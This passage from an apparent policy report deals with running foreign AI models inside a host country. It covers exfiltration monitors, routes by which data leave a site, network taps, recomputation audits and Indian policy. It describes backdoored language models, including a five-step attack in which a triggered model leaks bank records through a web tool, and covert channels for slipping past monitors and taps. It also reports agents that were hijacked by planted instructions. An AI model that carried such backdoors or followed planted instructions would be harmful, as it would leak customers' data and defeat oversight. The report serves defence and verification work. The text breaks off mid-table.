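The monitor detected every simulated attack of the simpler kind and never raised a false alarm. Keeping the random numbers away from the inference server is therefore worth some effort, for example by having a separate machine make the final choice of token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the numbers would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server.

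Against the stronger attacker, the monitor's success depended on the model. It almost always failed on two of the four models tested, both "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Small rounding differences may change which parts a token goes through, which would make honest answers noisier and an attack easier to hide. Four models are too few to prove this explanation, but many large models have this design, so a developer should measure the noise of its own system before relying on the monitor.

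Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a simpler alarm based on the earlier classes, which went off at the first token classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences of 250 answers and missed the simpler attacker completely, because that attacker's tokens were classed as suspicious but not dangerous. They devised this alarm themselves because the earlier paper had not specified one, so its failure does not refute that paper's limit on leakage. It does show why a low error rate per token is not enough. The honest sequences contained 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, so an error rate of 0.01% would produce five to eleven false alarms in each.

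The test conditions were favourable. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and each server handled one request at a time. The 1,000 sequences for each setting were drawn repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so they show little about how the monitor would perform on new traffic. The guarantee of at most 1% holds only if the server was honest during calibration, and only while the prompts, the model and the machines resemble those used then. A bank that launched a new chatbot or updated its chip software might have to calibrate again.

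### What a slow leak can carry

The monitor missed every attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.03 bits per token. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so at this rate the thief would need

8 × 10^12 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2.7 × 10^14 tokens.

If a token is about four bytes of text, that is more than 1,000 terabytes of answers. A service that sends one terabyte a day would take almost three years to send them, even if every answer carried hidden data. A thief who accepted a less precise copy of the weights would need fewer answers, but collecting them would probably still take many months.

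Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still leak through answers. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. In the confidential-computing design described earlier, the operator already stores the encrypted weights and lacks only the key, so leaking the key would amount to leaking the whole model. The software that chooses tokens should therefore have no access to the key, and the enclave should erase the key from its working memory once it has decrypted the weights.

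### Using the check in a host country

If the developer ran the trusted server in its own country, a sample of the host's prompts would cross the border every day, and the host would lose the main benefit of local hosting. The server must therefore be inside the host's boundary.

The trusted server puts a second copy of the weights in the host country. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything it sends out except its verdicts. At one kilobyte a day to the developer, leaking a terabyte would take about 2.7 million years. The server can also do without the software that makes commercial services fast, so inspectors from both sides would have less code to read. It might also stay disconnected most of the time. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that small faults were harder to detect when the checker's chips or software differed from the provider's. The two sides would therefore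 have to balance simple software against a close match with the machines under inspection.

The log is at least as important as the server. Data that leave without a log entry are not checked, and a dishonest operator could log an innocent answer while sending a different one. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose that no message should leave unless it matches a recorded request. In a locally run data centre, the developer would have little reason to trust a log that only the operator controls. Recording devices at the network boundary that both sides have inspected could provide a more trustworthy log.

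When the check flags an answer, someone may have to read it, and it may contain a customer's bank records. The developer does not need to see the text. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and reviewing only the accounts or machines with unusually high counts. The host could appoint local reviewers and send the developer the totals. Other responses, such as slowing down an account, isolating a server or generating the answer again, don't require anyone to read the answer.

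Replaying answers would also help the host, because it shows whether the operator is running the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model with its weights compressed to four bits, a common way to save money, from about 300 tokens of output. A ministry paying for the full model would want to know this. It cannot run the check alone when the weights are secret, so it would have to rely on the shared server.

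In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the server ran the model correctly without anyone rerunning it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-weight model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

None of this protects weights that the operator can copy directly from a server's memory or disks. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access, and their check does not cover signals outside the text, such as small delays between messages. Operators can make such signals harder to use by sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths. Replay would not detect distillation either, because distillation uses unaltered answers.

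The check is therefore most useful in foreign-run hosting, where the developer trusts the people in the building but fears an intruder in the software. In locally run hosting, it is worth using only after protected hardware or jointly controlled guards have blocked the easier routes, when answers may be one of the few ways out left. A compromised server could also pass one customer's prompts to another user in its answers. A few pages of text, like a key, are small enough to leave without setting off the alarm.

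## How can the host check that its data do not reach the developer?

Ordinary functions of commercial AI services, such as error reports and technical support, can send a host's prompts abroad without anyone breaking in. A developer that wants those prompts therefore rarely needs to hide data in the model's answers, which takes skill.

### Six routes out of the data centre

| Route | How data leave | Control | What the host can observe |
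|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and telemetry | Software sends error reports, usage records or whole prompts to the developer | Keep logs in the country; let the machines contact only approved addresses | Which addresses the machines contact and how much they send, but not the content of encrypted messages |
| Remote support | An engineer abroad opens a session and sees prompts | Local staff approve, watch and record each session | When each session took place and what the engineer saw |
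| Abuse monitoring | The developer keeps prompts to look for misuse | Run the filter locally and keep flagged prompts in the country | Whether records leave, but not what the developer does with any it receives |
| Failover | The service sends requests to another country when local machines fail or are full | Disable foreign regions and accept some refused requests | Whether requests fail, as they should, when staff switch off the local machines in a test |
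| Outside tools | The model puts part of a prompt into a web search or a request to another program | Allow only local tools, or make every request pass through a local filter | The full text of each request, if the filter reads it before encryption |
| Fine-tuned weights | The developer takes home a model adapted to the host's records | Store the changes in a separate file that stays in the country | Large outgoing transfers, but not a copy on a disk in someone's bag |

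A local operator can make most of these observations on its own network. When a foreign cloud company runs the hosting, that company has the network records, so an Indian bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to rely on AWS or an outside auditor.

Logs deserve the most attention because they may contain everything. In January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could produce the conversations only because they were on its servers. Users' corrections can be more useful to a developer than their questions, since they show where the model went wrong.

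A service can also store prompts outside its logs. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, runs other companies' models on chips in India. Lakshmi T describes a cache in Sarvam's system that keeps processed parts of earlier prompts in GPU memory and shared storage, which saves work when a long conversation continues. Sarvam offers to store no prompts or answers if a customer asks. The customer should ask whether the offer covers the cache, and how soon the system empties it.

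Fine-tuned weights can reveal the host's data, which is easy to overlook because they don't look like data. In the toy model that estimates flat prices, training on one sale raised the first weight by 0.05 and the second by 0.003. Someone with both versions of the model can divide the first change by the second to get 16.7, the flat's floor area per room. If they also know the step size and guess that the flat had three rooms, they can work out that it measured 50 square metres and sold for 10 more than the estimate. The weight changes in a large model combine the effects of millions of examples, so they are much harder to read, but researchers have repeatedly extracted passages of training text from language models.

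### Tests that need no help from the developer

A local operator can block all outgoing traffic except answers to users and see what stops working. If the model no longer starts, it probably depends on a remote key or licence server. If it runs but a monitoring program reports errors, the operator has found a telemetry link. The test should include a restart and last several days, because some programs send reports in batches.

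The host can also plant canaries, which are fake records that it will recognise later. A bank might put an invented customer into its prompts, with a unique account number and a web address that it has shared with nobody else. If a visitor opens the address, some person or program outside the bank has probably seen the prompt. If a later version of the model can complete the account number, the developer has almost certainly trained on the bank's data. Finding neither sign is only weak evidence that the data stayed private, because the developer could read the prompts without opening the address, and models do not memorise most text that appears only once in their training data.

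### Running the model without any connection

The most thorough control is an air gap, with no cable or radio link between the machines and an outside network. Staff use the model over an internal network, and updates arrive on disks that the operator checks. An air gap closes every route in the table except disks that people carry out, including those holding fine-tuned weights.

An air gap is also easier to verify than software. Inspectors can trace cables, remove wireless parts and search visitors without seeing the developer's code or holding its keys. Even if the program secretly logged every prompt, the developer could not collect the log without getting a disk out of the building.

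Google made Gemini, a closed model, generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025. Singaporean government agencies were among the early customers.

Such a site needs enough machines for its busiest hour, because it cannot borrow any from elsewhere. If peak demand is five times the average, four-fifths of the capacity is idle on average. Large models also need a lot of memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That takes up nearly all the memory of a server with eight B200 chips and leaves very little for users' conversations. In *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, Viswanathan and Wadehra doubt that Indian banks will buy such hardware and think renting it would cost them too much.

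The model also becomes outdated, security fixes arrive late, and nobody can use it to search the web. The developer can no longer see misuse or cut off access remotely. It cannot run the key service from its own country, so the key to the weights must be kept on site or brought by a trusted visitor. A developer may therefore prefer to offer an older model.

Smaller models avoid much of the cost. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* describes EKA-1, an Indian model with 26 billion weights that can run behind an air gap. At one byte per weight, it fits on a single modern chip, but it will not match the largest models on hard tasks.

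### India and Chinese open-weight models

On 16 November 2026 Sarvam announced Token Factory, a service that offers Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM alongside Google's Gemma and Sarvam's own models. Sarvam says that it already processes more than 450 billion tokens a day with one DeepSeek model, and that it sends no prompts to the foreign developers. The announcement caused an argument in India, partly because Sarvam had received public support to build Indian models.

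Pranay Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy, of the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, had already argued for such hosting in *Let's make China work for us, securely*, published in Hindustan Times. They describe weights as a "static file" on Indian hardware. The Chinese developer has no connection for receiving data or withdrawing the model, whereas a US company processes every query that an Indian bank sends to Claude or ChatGPT. They conclude that hosting Chinese weights may leave India less dependent on foreigners than using US services, and that regulators should look at where data flow and who controls the machines instead of where the weights come from.

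The Indian government has mostly accepted the part of this argument about data. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek on its own servers to address privacy concerns (Business Standard, *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns*). In October 2026 Krishnan, of the IT ministry, contrasted proprietary models with open-weight ones that India could use without sending data abroad, and called for "a judicious mix" of the two (The Tribune, *Use of proprietary AI models poses data transfer risks*). On 25 November he said that hosting Chinese models broke none of the principles of the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that had supported Sarvam. He added that the government itself used "some of these services", but did not say which (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*).

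Officials are more cautious about critical work. Ojha's *सरकार ने OpenAI और Anthropic के AI मॉडल्स को मंत्रालयों में इस्तेमाल* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the IT ministry told other ministries not to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models for now. Unnamed officials said in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. As they described it, that policy would also cover Chinese weights on Indian machines. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the defence sector is building its own air-gapped models.

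In June the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, published draft guidance that would have required banks to test every vendor's model independently, whatever certificates the vendor had. According to DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), contracts would also have had to give both the bank and the RBI audit rights. A bank could have obtained those rights from Sarvam, but hardly from DeepSeek, with which it has no contract.

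The RBI's final guidance of 3 December is looser. If a bank cannot see a model's design or training data, it may test the outputs against benchmarks and check that they are stable, as Kumari (2026) explains in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*. Models that can use tools or take actions need extra safeguards, including human oversight. The RBI set no deadline, but a bank remains responsible for the results of any outside model it uses, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. In October, the telecoms regulator proposed similar responsibility for phone companies.

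Neither regulator has decided whether a locally hosted Chinese model is safe. India's planned AI law may include a general rule. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reports that, according to officials, they may discuss testing powerful models in a closed environment before release.

### What a file of weights can do

Kotasthane and Reddy are right that weights send nothing by themselves, because they are only numbers until a program uses them. But a model download may also contain code. Files in Python's older "pickle" format can run commands when opened, and some models come with their own loading code. An operator can avoid running such code by accepting only formats that hold plain numbers, such as safetensors, and by using inference software it has reviewed. In *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*, Barik mentions software dependencies,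 access controls and the model's behaviour as concerns that local hosting does not resolve.

A model's behaviour is harder to check because a developer can train in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of later safety training.

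A backdoor can leak data if the bank gives the model tools. An attack could work like this:

1. The developer trains the model to respond to a rare phrase by looking up customer records and putting them into a web address.
2. An Indian bank downloads the model and connects it to its customer database, its email and a tool that opens web pages.
3. An accomplice of the developer sends the bank an email that contains the phrase.
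4. The model processes the email, retrieves some records and asks the tool to open a page whose address contains them.
5. The accomplice owns the website and reads the records in its log of visits.

The developer had no link to the bank until the bank's own web tool created one. Removing the tool closes this route to the backdoor. A customer working with the developer might still get data through the model's answers, so the model should have access only to records that the current user may see.

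Kotasthane and Reddy acknowledge the risk of hidden triggers but reply that it is not specific to open-weight models. This is true, and the buyer of a closed model is less likely to find a trigger because it can't inspect the weights. However, their reply applies only to a choice between two foreign models. A ministry choosing between a foreign model and a weaker domestic one still has to decide how much the risk matters.

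### Evidence from tests of foreign models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own servers and published the results in September 2025. It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they processed. Agents that used DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents that used leading US models. In the simulations, some hijacked agents sent users' login details to the attacker.

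CAISI measured weak resistance to manipulation, which a model can have without a backdoor. For a bank, the result could be the same as with a backdoor, because any outsider who can get text into a weak model's input may be able to extract data. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so a host has good reason to repeat the test. Anyone can download the same weights to do so.

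In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to neutral requests had severe security flaws. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planted this behaviour, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The test detected a real change in behaviour but could not show whether anyone had intended it.

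Searches for deliberately planted behaviour have had some success. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. One team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The other three also had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded. A host with an open-weight model would have more access than the first team but less than the others, because developers usually publish the weights but not the training data.

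In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. Models often memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce them and searches the output for possible triggers. Microsoft tested the method on models with up to 14 billion weights, about a two-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw each time would be harder to find.

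An outsider might also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge by getting a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 such documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made models produce gibberish. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. A backdoor that steals data would be harder to build.

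### Why a model's origin is hard to establish

Banning models from a particular country may not avoid these risks, because developers often build models from other models. NVIDIA, for example, made some of its Nemotron models by training Alibaba's Qwen weights further, and a ban based on the publisher's nationality would miss the Chinese weights in them. The US company Thinking Machines has disclosed that it drew on Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model.

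New training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially designed backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. These experiments do not show that backdoors usually survive either process.

Chang and colleagues, who work for the technology companies Cisco and VAIL, tested whether fingerprints could reveal a model's ancestry. Cisco's tool compares the weights themselves, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family:

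| Documented origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of similar models, Cisco's tool | Qwen share of similar models, VAIL's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| For comparison: Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools ranked the groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents. But these group averages would not settle a dispute about one model. By VAIL's measure, even the models with NVIDIA's own weights resembled Qwen more often than the catalogue average, possibly because NVIDIA used Qwen to write some of its training data. Shared designs or data can also make unrelated models look similar.

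Chang and colleagues propose that buyers ask for a "model bill of materials", a list of the models and other components that went into a product, and use fingerprints to check it. A ministry could use the list to identify which older models to examine for known backdoors, but the list would be only as complete as the developer's records.

Tampering after release is easier to detect. If the developer publishes a hash of the original weights, the operator can compare it with the hash of its own copy. Compressing the weights changes the hash, so an operator that needs a smaller version should make it from a verified original instead of downloading one from an unknown source.

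### Evaluation tools for buyers

The US think tank IFP has proposed that American exporters supply "sovereign evaluations toolkits", packages of hardware and software that would let foreign buyers test for themselves how well a model performs and whether it meets local rules. IFP made the proposal to the Commerce Department for the American AI Exports Program and suggested developing the toolkits with CAISI.

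IFP also hopes the toolkits will make buyers trust American models more than competing ones. A host should therefore be able to read the testing software, run it on models from any country and add its own tests. It should keep some tests secret so developers cannot train their models to pass them. Indian inspectors would also want tests in Indian languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil.

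The inspectors could look for leaks by running the model in a sealed copy of a bank's system, filled with fake customer data, and recording every request it makes to a tool. They would test it with ordinary work, hostile emails and any triggers that researchers have already found. With a closed model, they would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the version.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can show. If inspectors try 3,000 typical prompts and find no leak, they can be 95% confident that the model leaks on fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. A bank that handles a million requests a day could still have almost 1,000 leaks daily. The calculation also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the test. If the model leaks only when it receives a particular sequence of eight words from a list of 10,000, there are 10^32 possible sequences, and trying a billion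 a second would take about 3 × 10^15 years.

A host cannot treat a passed test as proof that a model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing inputs and outputs would find. Nobody is known to have done this to a leading language model.

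Restricting the model's tools and network access is therefore the safer protection for data, because it works even if inspectors never find the trigger. A bank can let the model use only a local copy of selected websites and require an employee to approve any outgoing message. These limits do not make the model's work trustworthy. If programmers use the model to write code for the bank's other systems, a flaw planted in that code could later let an attacker into those systems, so someone needs to review the code before the bank uses it.

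## Can traffic records and recomputation show what a data centre ran?

An operator can log everything its machines receive and send, but it can also edit the log or leave entries out. A network tap, a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through it, gives an inspector a record that the operator cannot change afterwards. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for such taps, intended for agreements between rival states under which one state's inspectors would check what another's data centre had been computing. A host country and a foreign developer distrust each other in a similar way, except that each has both information to protect and a reason to inspect the other.

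### From cable to hash

The taps have to cover every cable between the AI machines and the outside world. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The request arrives encrypted. A gateway in the data centre decrypts it and passes it through the tap to the AI machines. The answer takes the same route in reverse.
2. The tap overwrites the parts of each message's header (the addressing information at the front) that a sender could use to hide data. It also holds messages back for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
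3. The tap computes one hash for each group of messages and immediately sends it to the inspector, who stores it with its time of arrival. The hash is a commitment, because the operator cannot later find different messages that produce it.
4. The operator stores the messages themselves, with a list of the prompts and answers that belong to each hash.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the messages behind them.
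6. The operator delivers the messages to a sealed facility, which hashes them again. If the hashes match, the facility checks the contents against the rules and reports only the result.

Suppose each hash covers 150 messages, each message carries one token, and two prompts receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other. If the inspector picks that hash, the operator has to produce both.

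An inspector could work out very short messages from their hashes by guessing. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary in advance and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could take a month to try the likely sequences of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing about 100 messages together. A bank's standard letters may be easier to guess than ordinary text, since only a name and an amount change, so the bank would want each hash to cover more text.

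### How each side checks the other's device

The tap reads every prompt and answer, so the operator would not want the inspector to build it, but the inspector would not trust one that the operator had built. Confidential computing handles this with a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues instead have each side supply some of the processors and watch the other side's.

The inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The processor's only outgoing connection is an optical fibre with a splitter, which sends part of the light to the operator. The operator therefore sees every bit that the inspector receives, and can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that nothing else is leaving. A splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres. It has no electronics that could hide a program, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

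The inspector's processor might still send signals through small changes in the timing or brightness of its light. The operator removes these changes by adding a device that receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that this device has not altered the hashes.

The random numbers that the tap writes into message headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send secret messages. Each side's device picks a number and sends a commitment to it. Once both commitments have been exchanged, the two sides reveal their numbers and the tap combines them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side is honest.

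### Recomputation in a sealed room

A matching hash proves that the operator has supplied the original messages, but not that the promised model wrote the answers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how to check whether it did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the paper as a working draft in 2026 and invited readers to find mistakes.

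The draft proposes a small sealed audit room inside the data centre, so confidential records never leave the site. The room contains at least three groups of machines: one the operator trusts, one the inspector trusts and one from a third party. They use different hardware and software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Each group receives the same records, repeats the computation and checks whether the job followed the rules, for example whether it was inference with an approved model. No result leaves the room unless the groups agree.

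Fast AI chips are too complex for anyone to rule out a hidden back door. Each party therefore controls its fast chips through a much simpler device. This device gives the chips the prompt but not the recorded answer, and compares their output with that answer itself, so a compromised chip cannot fake a match.

If the operator cannot produce messages that fit a hash, it has failed the check. A different answer on recomputation is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the job or its settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The draft recommends testing the system in advance to learn which harmless faults occur, and agreeing on how to investigate a mismatch. In a hosting contract, the parties should also agree whether the developer may suspend the service during the investigation.

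Recomputation works best if it reproduces the recorded answer exactly. Fixed-seed replay tolerates small rounding differences, in which Cankaya and colleagues estimate an attacker could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. A typical national site would be much smaller. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the output of a 256-GPU unit at 385,000 tokens a second, and at that rate leaking the model would take more than six years.

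In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that common inference software gives exactly repeatable answers if the auditor knows the right settings and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. The settings include the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. The audit room does not need the same chips, because an emulator can reproduce the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs in software. The emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept, which Cankaya demonstrated on a model with four billion weights. Exact recomputation also makes it harder to slip an undeclared request into a batch, because the extra request can change the rounding in the declared ones.

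### How many records to check

Repeating every computation would require a lot of extra machines, so inspectors check a random sample. The sum is the same as in the earlier search for leaks with test prompts. If 0.1% of the records break the rules and every check recognises a violation, the chance that 3,000 random records are all harmless is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05,

so the chance of catching at least one violation is about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters: 3,000 checks show about as much for a billion records as for a million. To have the same chance of catching violations in 1% of the records, inspectors need only about 300 checks. For 0.01%, they need about 30,000. These numbers double if a check recognises only half of the violations it examines.

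Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. If only one record in a million shows the operator sending a customer's file to the developer, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A host worried about such leaks should have the audit room examine every message addressed to the developer, which is feasible because there should be very few of them.

Sampling also can detect a violation only after it has happened, so it works only by deterrence, as tamper-evident seals do. The MIRI draft assumes a cheater that wants to stay hidden, such as a state that would lose a valuable agreement if caught.

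### Work that leaves no record

An operator could fine-tune the model at night without sending anything through the taps, but it would then have trouble using the result. If it answered customers with the altered model, recomputation with the original weights would give different answers. If it sent the altered weights over the network, it could not explain the traffic. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The taps would do little to keep training data out, because the design does not limit what people can put into prompts.

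The draft therefore adds resource accounting, which compares the work in the records with the work the chips could have done. A unit of 256 GPUs that can produce 385,000 tokens a second could produce about 33 billion a day. If a day's records contain 20 billion, roughly 40% of the capacity is unexplained. The chips may have been idle, which is normal when customers are asleep, or they may have been training. Electrical measurements could help distinguish the two. The draft says little about how accurate the accounting would be, because the research behind it was still unpublished.

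Memory wiping removes data that an operator may be hiding on a machine. The inspector fills the machine's entire memory with random numbers and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that secretly keeps other data has no room for some of them. If the hidden data take up 1% of the memory, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing number, the same chance that 300 random checks have of finding a violation when 1% of records contain one.

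A machine could cheat by fetching the missing numbers from a neighbouring machine. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine, or try to detect it by timing the responses. Memory in the same machine responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used such timing to distinguish two servers' memories over a network.

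Wiping the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. A wipe would destroy an unfinished training run unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere. The two sides could also use a wipe when a contract ended, though it would not reveal copies on other machines.

### Who may see what in a hosted deployment

With a hosted model, both the host and the developer are inspectors, so they have to agree on who may see what. One way to divide the evidence would be:

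| Evidence | Who records or keeps it | What the host may examine | What the developer may examine | Who may take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the traffic | The taps send a copy to each side | All of them | All of them | Both |
| Destination addresses | The operator | All of them, to find messages to the developer | Totals only, since addresses can identify customers | The host |
| Prompts and answers | The operator, on site | A sample, plus every message to the developer, in the audit room | The same sample, through machines in the audit room | Neither |
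| Weights and secret inference software | The developer, on machines in the audit room | Only whether the answers match | Whether the copy in use is unaltered | Neither |
| Batch sizes, software versions and list of jobs | The operator, on site | Full details in the audit room | Full details in the audit room | Neither, except for agreed totals |
| Results of the checks | The audit room sends a copy to each side | All of them | All of them | Both |

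The audit room must hold both the weights and the prompts. In the original design, the inspector's own machines would process them, so the host would program computers that held the developer's weights. The MIRI draft allows practically no leakage from this room to the inspector, because even a few leaked bits could matter.

Hosting could reduce this risk by dividing the work differently. The developer would supply the fast machines that hold the weights, and a simple device belonging to the host would send them prompts and compare their answers with those customers received. The host would never handle the weights, and the developer's machines would have no connection for sending prompts back to the developer. The host would have to accept the developer's choice of reference model, but matching answers would show that customers were served the same model.

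Storage conflicts with privacy, because the operator has to keep prompts and answers for as long as an inspector may ask for them. A bank could object to this as much as to a developer's retention rule. The parties could make their random selection every day and delete everything else, but they would then lose the chance to re-examine old records with better software, which the draft describes as an advantage.

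Confidential computing also conflicts with the taps. When users encrypt their prompts for an enclave, the tap can hash only the encrypted messages, and the operator has no key to decrypt them later. The enclave would have to release keys to the audit room, and both sides would need to approve the code that releases them. In the note on network taps, Cankaya lists encrypted traffic as an unsolved design problem that will become more common as NVIDIA extends its protection.

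### Prototypes and cost

No one has demonstrated the complete device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, about a twentieth of the roughly 770 megabits a second that a unit of 256 GPUs sends out at full speed. Individual parts are already fast enough. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits a second.

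The materials would be cheap. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, the note estimates about 600 gigabits a second of outgoing answers and allows for 100 times as much traffic. Handling that would take about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical components at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. This is roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion the note gives as the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate leaves out engineers, guards and the audit room, which would be a larger share of the cost at a small site.

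Storing a year of answers from 256 GPUs would take about 3,000 terabytes, because services often wrap each token in some 250 bytes of formatting. The disks would cost about €54,000, at the €500 that Cankaya and colleagues assume for 28 terabytes, while the unit itself is worth around $10 million. Compression would lower the storage cost. A tap failure may cost more than the disks, because it would cut off the unit's customers, and the note estimates the revenue at stake at about $100,000 a day.

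Taps could also go on the links between chips, where they might capture traces of training that taps at the edge of the data centre would miss. The note puts their cost at 0.2–1.5% of the cost of the whole site. Copper cables inside a rack are particularly hard to tap without the manufacturer's help.

### What the taps can miss

A reader commenting publicly on the MIRI draft objected that governments and companies could build data centres without the inspectors' knowledge, and said the system would at least need chip tracking that both sides trusted. The author agreed that the problem was very important but considered it outside the draft's scope, and expected the solutions to be more political than technical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help with.

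An operator hosting a model could use undeclared chips at another site to distil it. Taps in Mumbai would also miss anything a developer does abroad with prompts it already holds.

Participants in another public discussion disagreed about how much performance would be lost by making computation exactly repeatable. One pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a minimal loss and Thinking Machines reports 5%. Another replied that the loss might be higher in OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services. A developer could measure the loss on its own system to settle this for that system.

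The taps also depend on data having no other way out of the building. Machines can leak signals by radio or through the power supply. According to the MIRI draft, keeping such leaks below a kilobit a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second.

An operator could send out information by faking a machine breakdown in the middle of an answer and choosing where the answer stops. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that each faked failure conveys up to 13 bits, so leaking a key would take about 20 of them. A site with 200,000 GPUs has that many genuine failures in five hours. A site with 256 GPUs would take more than five months to have that many, so 20 in one day would look suspicious.

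*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that cheaters will be able to get round taps and similar devices until research has progressed substantially. It also limits its analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Many national sites will have fewer chips, but a few hundred are enough to fine-tune a model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace much of the audit room. The developer would publish a commitment to its weights, and the operator would later prove that those weights produced a given answer. Inspectors could check the proof without seeing the weights or processing the prompts on their own machines.

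Such proofs have become much faster. The earlier estimate of 18 days for one answer assumed that zkLLM, the system in question, needs a separate proof for every token, as a participant in the public discussion also argued. Newer systems avoid this by proving one pass over the finished text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives figures for two of them, Solberg's own system and FlashProve, which Anthropic developed:

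| System | Model tested | Speed on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
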